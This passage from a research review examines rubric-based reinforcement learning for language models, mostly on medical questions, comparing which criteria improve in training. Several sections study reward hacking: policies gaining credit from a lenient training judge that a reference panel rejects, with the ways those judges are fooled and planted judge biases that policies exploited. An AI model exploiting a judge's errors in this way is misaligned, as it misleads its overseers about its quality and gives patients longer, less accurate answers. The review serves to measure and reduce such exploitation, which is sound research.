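The three sets of results are fairly consistent. Many criteria give the policy no signal at first, some remain too hard for it during training, and others stop giving a signal because the policy has learned to meet them. But the percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into one trend.

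| Work | When counted | Who wrote the criteria | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues | Before training | Physicians and paid contributors | GPT-5.4-mini | 17–26% of criteria saturated, 20–33% never-met |
| Xia and colleagues, first version | During training | Language models, from reference answers | Qwen3-32B | Over 83% of samples with a never-met criterion, over 57% with a suppressed one |
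| Xia and colleagues, revised | During training | Language models, from reference answers | A language model | Over 25% of samples with a suppressed criterion |
| *RARE* | During training | GPT-5.4, from differences between the policy's own scripts | Qwen3.7-Plus | Rising cumulative share of original criteria saturated at least once |

Group size affects all of these counts, because a larger group is more likely to contain a response that scores differently from the rest. *RARE* tested this by taking subsets of its groups of eight responses. In cases where the full group showed a difference, the criterion appeared saturated 13.2% of the time with four responses and 4.73% of the time with six. Eight responses can miss differences too, so two laboratories can get quite different shares from the same policy and rubric.

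Judge errors can change the shares in either direction. In a test on 1,000 verdicts, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with a stronger reference judge 93.6% of the time. If the other 6.4% were random errors, about 65% of truly never-met criteria would get at least one pass in a group of sixteen responses and count as mixed. The real effect should be smaller, because a judge that misreads a criterion is likely to misread it for many responses. Still, some criteria probably look mixed only because the judge is inconsistent, and the policy can't learn anything useful from them. A judge that is consistently too generous can instead make a never-met criterion look saturated.

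The source of the rubric matters most at the start of training. GPT-5.4 wrote the original *RARE* criteria by comparing the quality of eight scripts from the untrained policy, so most of those criteria should begin as mixed. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria without reference to what a small model can do, so they may include criteria that the model always or never meets. The criteria in the image dataset of Tyagi and colleagues were particularly demanding, with about 31% never met and 17–18% saturated.

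Whether a criterion counts as saturated or never met depends partly on its phrasing. HealthBench subtracts points for faults such as unsafe advice. If no response contains the fault, the item "gives unsafe advice" has a pass rate of zero, even though this is the desired result. Tyagi and colleagues reverse such items for training, so that the same responses all pass. The total share of criteria without a signal is the same either way, but a never-met item in the original phrasing is not necessarily a failure.

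### Which kinds of criteria lack a signal

These counts don't show that training neglects the substantive criteria and rewards the superficial ones. A saturated criterion has no signal because the policy already satisfies it. If the policy started failing it in some responses, the criterion would become mixed and its signal would return. A never-met criterion may require difficult reasoning, but it may also be one that the policy could meet on request, as most were in the *RuACT* test.

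The weights are some evidence against the idea. If the idea were right and the weights were a fair guide to what matters in an answer, important criteria would lack a signal more often than minor ones, but Tyagi and colleagues found almost no difference. They also averaged the variance of the verdicts in each category over a training run that used their own method, which shifts weight towards criteria on which responses differ. Writing style had the lowest average, about 0.080 out of a possible 0.25, while the other five categories, including truthfulness and visual reasoning, ranged from 0.090 to 0.097. So the policy had slightly less to learn from style than from the more substantive categories, mainly because the untrained model already met most of the style criteria.

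These categories are only a rough guide to substance. One writing-style criterion requires an alphabetised bullet list and is worth 4 out of a possible 5 points. An instruction-following criterion worth 3 points requires only that the answer have two sections. A category average can therefore hide differences between trivial and demanding criteria in the same category.

The suppressed criteria aren't always the important ones, either. In Xia and colleagues' worked example, two criteria are worth 3 points each and two are worth 1. One of the 1-point criteria is suppressed because the responses that meet it each miss a 3-point criterion, while the best response in the group meets both 3-point criteria. Here GRPO's updates match the rubric's priorities, but they still discourage a behaviour that the rubric's writer wanted. In the fever example, the suppressed criterion was the correct dose,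 which had the highest weight. Each case adds one to the count of suppressed criteria.

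## Which kinds of criteria rise during ordinary rubric training

Counts of mixed criteria show where a policy could learn, but not whether it does learn there. The most detailed comparison of pass rates before and after training comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO and a static weighted sum. They compared the untrained and fully trained policies on the 12,956 medical criteria, about 26 for each of 500 prompts, that they had sorted by what the judge has to check.

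### Seven kinds of criteria before and after training

Topic-mention criteria only require the response to discuss something, such as treatment options. List criteria require several items, such as three symptoms, and specific-assertion criteria require one particular claim, such as the plasma claim in the anaemia example. To grade verified correctness, the judge has to work out whether what the response says is true. Constraints forbid something specific, such as making up eligibility criteria.

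| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After | Change in points | Headroom closed | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 | 47% | 22% |
| Topic mentions | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | 36% | 6% |
| Lists | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | 25% | 24% |
| Specific assertions | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | 16% | 45% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | 12% | 5% |
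| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | 5% | 1% |
| Constraints | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | falls | −2% |
| **All criteria** | **100%** | **29.2%** | **42.7%** | **+13.5** | **19%** | **100%** |

The table leaves out the 1.1% of the weight that fits none of these kinds. Each value in the last column is the kind's weight times its change, divided by the total.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained this model on the medical prompts twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. The table almost certainly describes the GPT-OSS-120B run, because the responses it is based on became 2.8 times as long, the same increase as in that run, compared with 4.1 times in the GPT-4o-mini run. Each pass rate also averages the verdicts of several judges, so a single lenient judge is unlikely to have produced the ranking, although judges can share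 a weakness.

The share of disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose fastest, from about a quarter to 60%, followed by topic mentions. Specific assertions gained about a third as many percentage points as disclaimers, but they supplied 45% of the rise in the total score because they carry half the total weight. Specific assertions, topic mentions and lists together account for three quarters of the rise, so most of the policy's gain came from including more of the facts that the rubrics ask for, rather than from adding disclaimers. By the end of training, it still missed two thirds of the specific assertions.

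The seven kinds of criteria rank in the same order whether gains are measured in points or as a share of headroom closed, but the distances between them change. Disclaimers gained six times as many points as style but closed only about four times as large a share of their headroom. Verified correctness ranks near the bottom on both measures. It started at 36%, so a lack of headroom can't explain its small gain. Constraints fell despite having 40 points of headroom.

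The policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues still failed 40% of style criteria, measured by weight, at the end of training, even though its answers had become much longer. This result fits poorly with their suggestion that a policy can saturate style criteria by writing long, heavily formatted answers, and with the broader view that training favours whatever is easy to satisfy. One possible reason for the failures is that many style criteria require plain language, which is harder to maintain as an answer includes more facts. Among answers to the same prompt, length correlated more strongly with the pass rate for disclaimers (0.42) than with the pass rate for style (0.11).

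### Weight, starting level and chance

Topic mentions carry 3.3% of the weight and started at 35.0%, while verified correctness carries 3.6% and started at 36.2%. Despite these similarities, topic mentions gained 23.4 points and verified correctness gained only 2.9. Neither the total weight of a kind of criterion nor its average starting level can explain a difference of that size.

Starting pass rates are also poor predictors of improvement across the rest of the table. In the simple model of independent criteria, the pass rate p of a criterion with weight w grows in proportion to w[p(1 − p)]². With equal weights, style (54% on average at the start) should therefore improve more than twice as fast as specific assertions (21%), but it gained less than half as many points.

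This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the formula applies to the pass rate of one criterion on one prompt. An average of 54% could mean that every style criterion is met on some attempts and missed on others, or that about half are saturated and the rest are never met. Tyagi and colleagues found low variance in style verdicts, which suggests that style is closer to the second case than the other kinds of criteria are.

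A kind of criterion can have a large share of the weight because each criterion carries many points or because there are many of them, but GRPO responds only to a criterion's weight relative to the other mixed criteria on its prompt. The 49.4% for specific assertions is spread over thousands of unrelated facts, so a policy that learns to mention haemodilution in answers about anaemia is no closer to giving the right dose for a feverish child. But nearly the same disclaimer satisfies the criterion on hundreds of prompts, and every group that contains one reinforces the same habit. Topic mentions and lists come somewhere in between. This would explain why the first four rows of the table run from the most general behaviour to the most particular, but it is a guess that Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test.

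The more likely explanation for verified correctness and constraints is that they compete with the presence criteria, which reward added content even when it brings in errors. Both people and language models often write rubrics made up mainly of presence criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) observes that rubrics tend to describe what a good answer contains more than what it should avoid. In one of its examples, a question about detecting carbon dioxide, the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an accurate but needless remark about solubility also gets full marks.

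Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, because they couldn't afford more, so their results don't show how much the ranking would change with another random seed. The limited number of criteria adds further noise. If all kinds have similar weights per criterion, verified correctness has about 470 items, which gives its gain of 2.9 points a standard error of roughly three points and makes it hard to distinguish from no change. The fall in constraints is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but not certain. The gains for disclaimers, topic mentions and lists are much too large for noise from the number of criteria to explain.

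Repeated runs are feasible at this scale. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) averages its HealthBench training results over five seeds, with policies of up to 14 billion parameters. Breaking down the results of five such runs by kind of criterion would show whether correctness really does not change.

### The same policy on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also graded the checkpoints on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. Any change in HealthBench scores therefore reflects behavior the policy learned from other rubrics.

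| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After | Change in points | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 18.6% | 45.4% | 56.2% | +10.8 | 20% |
| Lists | 12.6% | 32.5% | 43.2% | +10.7 | 16% |
| Topic mentions | 4.7% | 40.1% | 48.7% | +8.6 | 14% |
| Specific assertions | 31.6% | 32.6% | 41.2% | +8.6 | 13% |
| Verified correctness | 7.8% | 68.5% | 73.2% | +4.7 | 15% |
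| Style | 8.6% | 59.1% | 60.3% | +1.2 | 3% |
| Constraints | 14.7% | 73.9% | 69.4% | −4.5 | falls |
| **All criteria** | **100%** | **47.4%** | **53.9%** | **+6.5** | **12%** |

Disclaimer criteria again rise the most, but only by a small margin, while style criteria barely change and constraint criteria fall. All the gains are smaller, as expected on rubrics the policy never trained on, and the gains for the four kinds of presence criteria that require content are much closer together.

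On HealthBench, verified correctness gained about half as many points as specific assertions but closed slightly more of its headroom, 15% against 13%. It started at 68.5%, partly because a response earns credit for every listed error it avoids. The claim that correctness lags is therefore well supported on the training rubrics, but on HealthBench it holds only when gains are measured in points. Constraints declined on both sets of rubrics by either measure.

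Another reason for caution is that a language model assigned the categories, and some of Mahmoud and colleagues' examples are debatable. Their HealthBench example of a constraint penalizes listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal, which is a factual error and could also count under verified correctness. Their example of a list requires the response to explain that venous dermatitis overlaps with other skin conditions, which looks like a specific assertion. Their example of a specific assertion requires reasons to seek medical advice, which is close to a safety disclaimer.

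If such mix-ups are random, the real differences between the kinds are larger than the tables show. Mix-ups are more of a problem for the two absence kinds, which moved in opposite directions on both sets of rubrics, because moving a few hundred items from one kind to the other could change both figures. The combined figure doesn't depend on how items are divided between the two kinds. It went from 51.6% to 49.6% on the training rubrics and from 71.2% to 70.9% on HealthBench, so absence criteria as a whole are better described as flat than as falling.

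### Other policies and other tasks

Few other papers report results by kind of criterion, and most of those also change something else about the training. They still help check whether the medical pattern is general.

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with an ordinary rubric reward as baselines for a new method. They scored the baseline trained on writing prompts on a creative-writing benchmark with 13 good qualities and nine faults, none taken from the training rubrics. Nine of the 13 qualities improved, most of them slightly, while elegance, coherence and the natural flow of sentences declined. The largest gain was in following instructions, from 15.95 to 16.66. Seven of the nine faults got worse, and three of them changed more than any of the good qualities: overwrought writing rose from 8.38 to 9.71, meandering from 6.99 to 8.26, and purple prose from 7.82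 to 8.84.

As in the medical results, the policy got better at including what the prompt asks for and worse at holding back. Several of the qualities that declined are stylistic, which fits the weak result for style. Because the benchmark applies the same 22 criteria to every story, no classifier had to sort the criteria into kinds.

Other groups have reported better results on the substantive criteria for medical policies. HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. On one group of HealthBench tasks, *Health-SCORE* (2026) improved Qwen3-32B on most axes, including accuracy, completeness and instruction following, while communication quality was about the same as with other methods. The communication result agrees with the small style gains in Mahmoud and colleagues' run, but the accuracy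 result seems to contradict theirs.

Much of the contradiction may come from the definitions. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the accuracy axis covers whether a response is factually correct, fits current clinical knowledge and admits uncertainty where the evidence is unclear. A criterion that asks for one correct fact can fall under this axis, but Mahmoud and colleagues would count it as a specific assertion, which is a presence criterion. Accuracy in this sense can rise because the policy states more correct facts, even if it also makes more mistakes. *Health-SCORE* also selects the criteria that suit each conversation before it computes the reward, so its policy didn't train on an ordinary fixed rubric.

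*ResidencyRL* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the view that training neglects substance. It trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated medical consultations and tested it on 200 new telehealth scenarios. The quality of the model's patient-management plans rose from 3.98 to 4.52 on a five-point scale, closing about half the gap to full marks. On 200 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it rose from 3.94 to 4.51. All three measures of communication also improved. Managing a patient takes clinical judgement, so adding a stock sentence would do little to improve a plan. However, the same automated rubric pipeline produced both the training reward and the test scores, so some of the gains may come from the model learning what this particular judge rewards. The starting model was also much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter one, and may already have produced good plans often enough for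 training to reinforce them.

Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, show a similar broad improvement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports clear gains in comprehensiveness, instruction following and readability, so the reports did not become harder to read as they became more comprehensive. But the system also had a new workflow for writing reports, and a specially trained model wrote its rubrics, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary rubric reward would do alone.

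Scores on constraints can also rise steeply. *VerIF* (2025) trained models to follow instructions with explicit requirements about length, keywords, format, content and style, and checked compliance with programs and a language-model judge. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the trained model improved on most types of requirement, especially those it had trained on, such as length and keywords. The exceptions were rules about how a response starts and ends, and rules about its language, where the model already scored 100%. A length limit bans saying too much, so the gain on length is a counterexample to any general rule that training neglects bans.

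The likely reason is that in *VerIF* the policy can read the requirement in its prompt. In medical rubric training the policy never sees the criteria, so it has to discover by trial and error that the rubric forbids something. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their untrained policy earned an average reward of 0.25 from the reference panel when it saw only the medical question, and 0.75 when its instructions also contained the rubric. The second figure overstates the policy's ability, because a criterion such as "states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass" gives away the answer. Showing the policy the rubric should help much less with verified correctness than with specific assertions, because a ban on false statements doesn't reveal what the correct answer is.

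How uneven the gains look depends a great deal on how demanding the rubric is for the model. *DRACO* (2026) trains agents on long tasks, and its reward from static rubrics reached the mid-90s, out of 100, within about 25 steps and stayed there. By the training judge's scores, a policy at that level misses only about 5% of the rubric weight. The medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues still missed 57% of the weight after five passes through its data.

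### Which criteria rise first

Finding the order in which criteria improved requires grades from intermediate checkpoints. A table of results from before and after training would look the same whether disclaimers rose in the first few dozen steps and then levelled off or overtook the factual criteria late in the run.

Mahmoud and colleagues graded eight checkpoints on their training rubrics and eleven on HealthBench. On HealthBench, scores on presence criteria rose steeply over the run, while scores on absence criteria stayed flat. The total score made about 60% of its eventual gain in the first 125 iterations and peaked around iteration 375. Absence criteria showed no rise even after presence criteria levelled off, when they should have started to improve if they were merely slow. This suggests that the two kinds of criteria compete, although a longer run might have shown a late rise.

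Hou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on timing, though they sorted criteria by difficulty rather than kind. For 16 health questions with 391 criteria, they sampled eight responses per question from the untrained Qwen3-4B. They called a criterion initially difficult if at most two of the eight responses met it, and initially well satisfied if at least six did. They then graded eight responses per question at three points in an ordinary rubric training run, giving every criterion equal weight.

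| Training step | All 391 criteria | 230 initially difficult | 100 initially well satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.8% | 16.1% | 78.1% |
| 200 | 43.9% | 21.1% | 81.1% |
| 300 | 46.8% | 25.9% | 82.5% |
| **Change from 100 to 300** | **+8.0** | **+9.8** | **+4.4** |
| **Headroom closed from 100 to 300** | **13%** | **12%** | **20%** |

The difficult criteria improved more than twice as much in points as the well-satisfied ones, but the well-satisfied criteria closed a larger share of their headroom. Reporting only one of these measures can make the run appear to favour one group or the other. The difficult group gained about five points in each interval, while the gain for the well-satisfied group fell from 2.9 points to 1.5. Even so, after 300 steps, about three quarters of the responses still failed the average difficult criterion.

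This comparison omits the first 100 steps, when the easier criteria probably made most of their progress. The group definitions can't replace the missing starting pass rates, because sorting criteria by eight responses exaggerates the differences between them. A criterion that the untrained policy meets 30% of the time has a 55% chance of being met by two responses or fewer, which would put it in the difficult group. Its pass rate would then seem to rise in a fresh sample, even without training. For the same reason, the well-satisfied group's pass rate would seem to fall, so its 78.1% at step 100 could represent a gain, a loss or no change. Every figure from step 100 onwards comes from fresh responses, so the later changes don't have this problem.

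The simple model predicts that the remaining 61 criteria, each met by three to five of the eight initial responses, should rise first. Subtracting the other two groups from the total gives a rate of roughly 60% for these criteria at step 100 and a little under 70% at steps 200 and 300. An early rise followed by a plateau would fit the prediction, but the estimate is rough because a one-point error in the total would shift it by six points.

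Another study, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), suggests that ordinary training misses attainable gains on criteria of medium difficulty as well as on the hardest. It sorts medical and science criteria into four bands each, according to how often the untrained policy meets them. It then compares plain GRPO with training on a reward that accounts for each criterion's difficulty and how well it separates strong responses from weak ones. The alternative scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher in seven of the eight bands, including every band from medium to very hard.

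Some evidence suggests that easier prompts also improve before harder ones. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, most of the improvement came between steps 100 and 500 of a 1,000-step run, and the later gains came from harder prompts with longer rubrics. However, this work used modified versions of the usual weighted-sum reward.

None of these results shows whether disclaimers rise before factual claims. The only step-by-step figures on this come from a single question in the work of Hou and colleagues, where a factual criterion rose before one that includes a disclaimer. A woman who is 35 weeks and 4 days pregnant asks whether she can drive from Reno to Lake Tahoe, which is about 2,100 feet higher. The criterion with the most weight, 10 points, requires the response to say that it doesn't replace personal medical advice and to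 recommend seeing an obstetric provider before the trip. None of the eight responses met it before training, at step 100 or at step 200, and three met it at step 300. A factual criterion worth 8 points requires the response to explain that labour could begin at this stage. No responses met it before training, two did at step 100, one at step 200 and four at step 300.

The kind of criterion that improved most in Mahmoud and colleagues' run made no visible progress here for 200 steps. The compound requirement may be the reason, because a response that recommends seeing a doctor without the accompanying statement gets no credit. The simple model also predicts a flat stretch followed by a rise for a behaviour that the policy rarely produces. But eight responses are a small sample, and even with a true pass rate of 20%, all eight would fail about one time in six. Hou and colleagues also chose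 the six criteria they report for this question partly because their own method ended ahead of the ordinary run on them, so these criteria probably make ordinary training look slower than it usually is.

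## Whether the credited gains hold up under other judges and tests

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model four times to find out how much of a rising reward comes from the training judge's mistakes. They used a weak judge and a strong judge, each on medical prompts and on science prompts, and kept all other settings identical. The reference panel regraded the responses.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed on 92.1% in both domains. The weak judge is a realistic choice because it is cheap, and Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a model of the same family and size.

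### New credits that the panel rejects

The main measure in this audit is the exploitation rate, which covers only the criteria that the training judge has just started to credit. A criterion is newly credited if the judge fails it at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, 25 iterations later. The rate is then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

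Suppose the judge newly credits an answer about anaemia for the plasma claim (5 points) and for advice to see a clinician (3 points). If the whole panel rejects the plasma claim but accepts the advice, the answer's exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. *Rubric Dropout* uses a related measure, the overclaim fraction, which isn't limited to new credits.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies trained on the medical prompts under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

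The judges' ordinary mistakes explain much of the starting level of wrong credits. The panel gave the untrained policy 24.6% of the medical rubric weight, while the weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly failed 6.8%. At those rates, roughly 37% of the weak judge's credits would be wrong even without training. The same calculation gives 18% for the strong judge, which is about the rate observed throughout the strong medical run. In science, it gives 43% for the weak judge and 17% for the strong one. Both are below the observed rates, so new credits there were less reliable than credits in general.

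The rate can also rise because correct new credits become scarcer, even if the number of false ones stays the same. The panel's scores suggest that this partly explains the rise. In the weak medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. So training against the weak judge improved the policy at first, but the later gains in that judge's reward were mostly errors in the policy's favour. In science, the panel's reward rose only from 0.302 to 0.357 before levelling off.

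Mahmoud and colleagues call their false-credit rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if unanimous rejections are usually right. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, the strong training judge scored 80.2 on macro-F1, about the same as the panel members, so there is little reason to prefer the panel when the two disagree. Some of the false credits in the strong runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored 76.3, and 74.5 in science, which supports the contrast between the judges better than it supports any exact rate. However, the experts graded responses from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against these judges.

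HealthBench gives a separate check, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The scores below cover the same 1,000 conversations at every checkpoint.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge run peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports a 25% loss, which doesn't match its own scores. The strong-judge run kept nearly all of its gain. The weak-judge run still ended well above the untrained policy, with about 62% of the strong-judge run's improvement.

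The fourth piece of evidence comes from the policy's own probabilities instead of another judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had each checkpoint write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, and under the weak judge it stopped shrinking partway through. Because the method still depends on the rubric, it can show that the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are the right ones.

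### What the judges wrongly accept

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The examples in the table are hypothetical answers to the anaemia question.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for advice to see a clinician and a list of warning signs, and the answer gives only the advice |
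| Implied content | 34.6% | The criterion asks why iron tablets help, and the answer recommends them without a reason |
| Loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the plasma claim, and the answer says only that blood changes in pregnancy |

These errors make some criteria easier to meet. A compound criterion becomes as easy as its easiest part, and a criterion that requires an explanation becomes as easy as one that requires only a recommendation. Making a specific assertion becomes little harder than mentioning the topic, which matters because specific assertions carry about half the weight of the medical rubrics. Criteria that require lists seem less affected. Answers with too few items account for only about 3% of the errors, perhaps because a judge can easily count items. The audit doesn't sort the errors by kind of criterion, so these links are inferences from the error types.

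The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same under both, in both domains and throughout training. The policy apparently didn't find new ways to fool the judge during training, and the judge just made more errors of the same types. The instructions to GPT-5.4 presuppose that the training judge was fooled, which weakens the analysis. GPT-5.4 is also a panel member, so the analysis can't reveal cases in which the panel was wrong.

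*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the audit documents these failures but overlooks their causes, and proposes planting known biases in a judge to see how training exploits them. In one such experiment, described in the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Policies took longer to exploit biases less closely tied to the task, which is consistent with the training rule if responses rarely earned undeserved credit from those biases at first.

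### Judging the same answers without a rubric

A judge that applies the rubric perfectly can still reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts from the untrained and fully trained policies of the strong-judge medical run. The three panel models judged which answer was better, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, they saw both answers in both orders and rated each from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

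The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. In 70% of the cases where both methods produced a majority winner, that winner was the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it. The same three models judged both times, so differences between judges can't explain the reversal.

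| Quality | Medical prompts, before | After | Change | HealthBench, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.60 | 5.44 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.78 | 4.36 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.42 | 4.04 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.82 | 5.56 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.11 | 5.14 | +0.03 |
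| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** | **−1.02** | **4.64** | **4.41** | **−0.24** |

On the medical prompts, only completeness improved under the rubric-free judges. Their safety ratings hardly changed, even though the policy met far more of the criteria for safety disclaimers.

The instructions for the rubric-free judges explain part of the result. They tell the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Conciseness is also one of the five qualities. A judge with these instructions will mark down long answers more than one that just picks the more useful answer. The preference for the untrained policy is therefore not a neutral measure of quality, and no human raters checked it.

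The decline was much smaller on HealthBench. The overall rating fell by a quarter of a point, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained policy in 57% of the cases where both methods produced a winner. The answers also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

Judge quality and growth in length both seem to matter across the four training runs. The ratings below come from GPT-5.4 alone, so the figure for the strong medical run differs slightly from the panel's.

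| Training run | Length after training | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Within each domain, the run with the weak judge produced longer answers and a larger drop in quality. But length can't fully explain the drop, because the science run with the weak judge lost more quality than the medical run with the strong judge, even though its answers grew less. Using the strong judge removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. The rest may come from what the rubrics leave out, although the strong judge's errors could also contribute.

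### Longer answers and more claims

The average length of the trained policy's medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see which criteria were associated with this growth, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked answers to 500 prompts across eight checkpoints and compared each answer with the average for its prompt. This adjustment keeps hard prompts, on which the policy meets fewer criteria and makes more errors, from distorting the result.

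The pass rate for presence criteria correlated with answer length (0.53), while the pass rate for absence criteria had almost no correlation with it (−0.005). On a subset of 200 prompts, the presence pass rate also correlated with the number of factual claims in an answer (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). For absence criteria, these correlations were 0.00 and −0.08. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where the correlations for presence criteria were 0.17 and 0.07.

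According to the paper, these correlations don't establish a cause. Adjusting for the prompt removes differences in difficulty but not the effect of training time. Presence criteria and length both rose over the run, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate, even if neither affects the other.

The share of claims that were false, as opposed to their number, had almost no correlation with the presence pass rate (−0.01) on the medical prompts. The rubric-free ratings are consistent with this. Their scale gives 5 for one or two false claims and 3 for three or four, so a fall from 4.85 to 4.00 corresponds roughly to a rise from 1.7 false claims per answer to 2.5, and the text grew much faster than that. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, although on HealthBench the share of false claims stayed level or rose during training. One more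 false statement about a medicine can still matter to a patient, however many true statements surround it.

### Tests with known answers

Multiple-choice and maths tests can be scored without a judge, so they can show whether rubric training improves anything besides rubric scores. Hou and colleagues ran two such tests on their ordinary rubric-trained baselines, MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry). Their training used the same judge as the audit's strong-judge runs and rubrics from the same public collection, but it used newer Qwen3 models and penalised overlong answers.

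Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that a language model wrote from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge had access to the source passage, but the policy did not. They tested the trained model on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems, and on two versions of GPQA.

| Test | Policy | Before | After | Change in points | Headroom closed |
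|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Qwen3-4B | 64.8% | 68.4% | +3.7 | 10% |
| MedQA | Qwen3-14B | 73.5% | 78.2% | +4.7 | 18% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-4B | 42.3% | 47.7% | +5.4 | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 56.0% | +3.4 | 7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | 32.3% | +8.1 | 11% |
| GPQA Main | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 33.9% | +8.7 | 12% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 52.9% | +2.8 | 6% |
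| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 85.4% | +0.9 | 6% |

Hou and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times. The MedQA gains are the most convincing because they are many times larger than the variation between repeats. GPQA-Diamond scores varied by about one to two points between repeats, so the 14B model's gain there is less certain than the 4B model's. Training the smaller model to imitate high-quality answers from the same collection lowered its scores by 5.0 points on MedQA and 5.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The imitation data weren't matched to the rubric data, but the result makes it unlikely that exposure to good answers alone explains the gains.

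The Llama results need more caution. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model scored at chance, and some of its gain could come from handling the format better. Bhattarai and colleagues also report only one training run and one answer per question, so the rise of less than a point on GSM8K may be noise. The policy's rubric score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, which closes 62% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 6–12% on the outside tests. Some difference is expected because these tests cover different material. But the same judge model gave both the training reward and the held-out score, so part of the larger gain may be specific to that judge.

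*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) adds some support. It tests a reward based on rubrics that combine factual criteria with criteria for the reasoning process. Among methods that trained only on the policy's own unaided responses, this reward gave the highest average score across maths, science and general-knowledge tests. However, the comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate scores.

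Better judging can also improve accuracy on such tests. *MetaRubric* compares its method with GRPO using a static judge on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. It reports accuracy 6.0 and 6.8 points higher for two Qwen3 models and 20.4 points higher for a small Gemma model. This suggests that models trained with an ordinary judge are less accurate than they could be.

### How both results can be true

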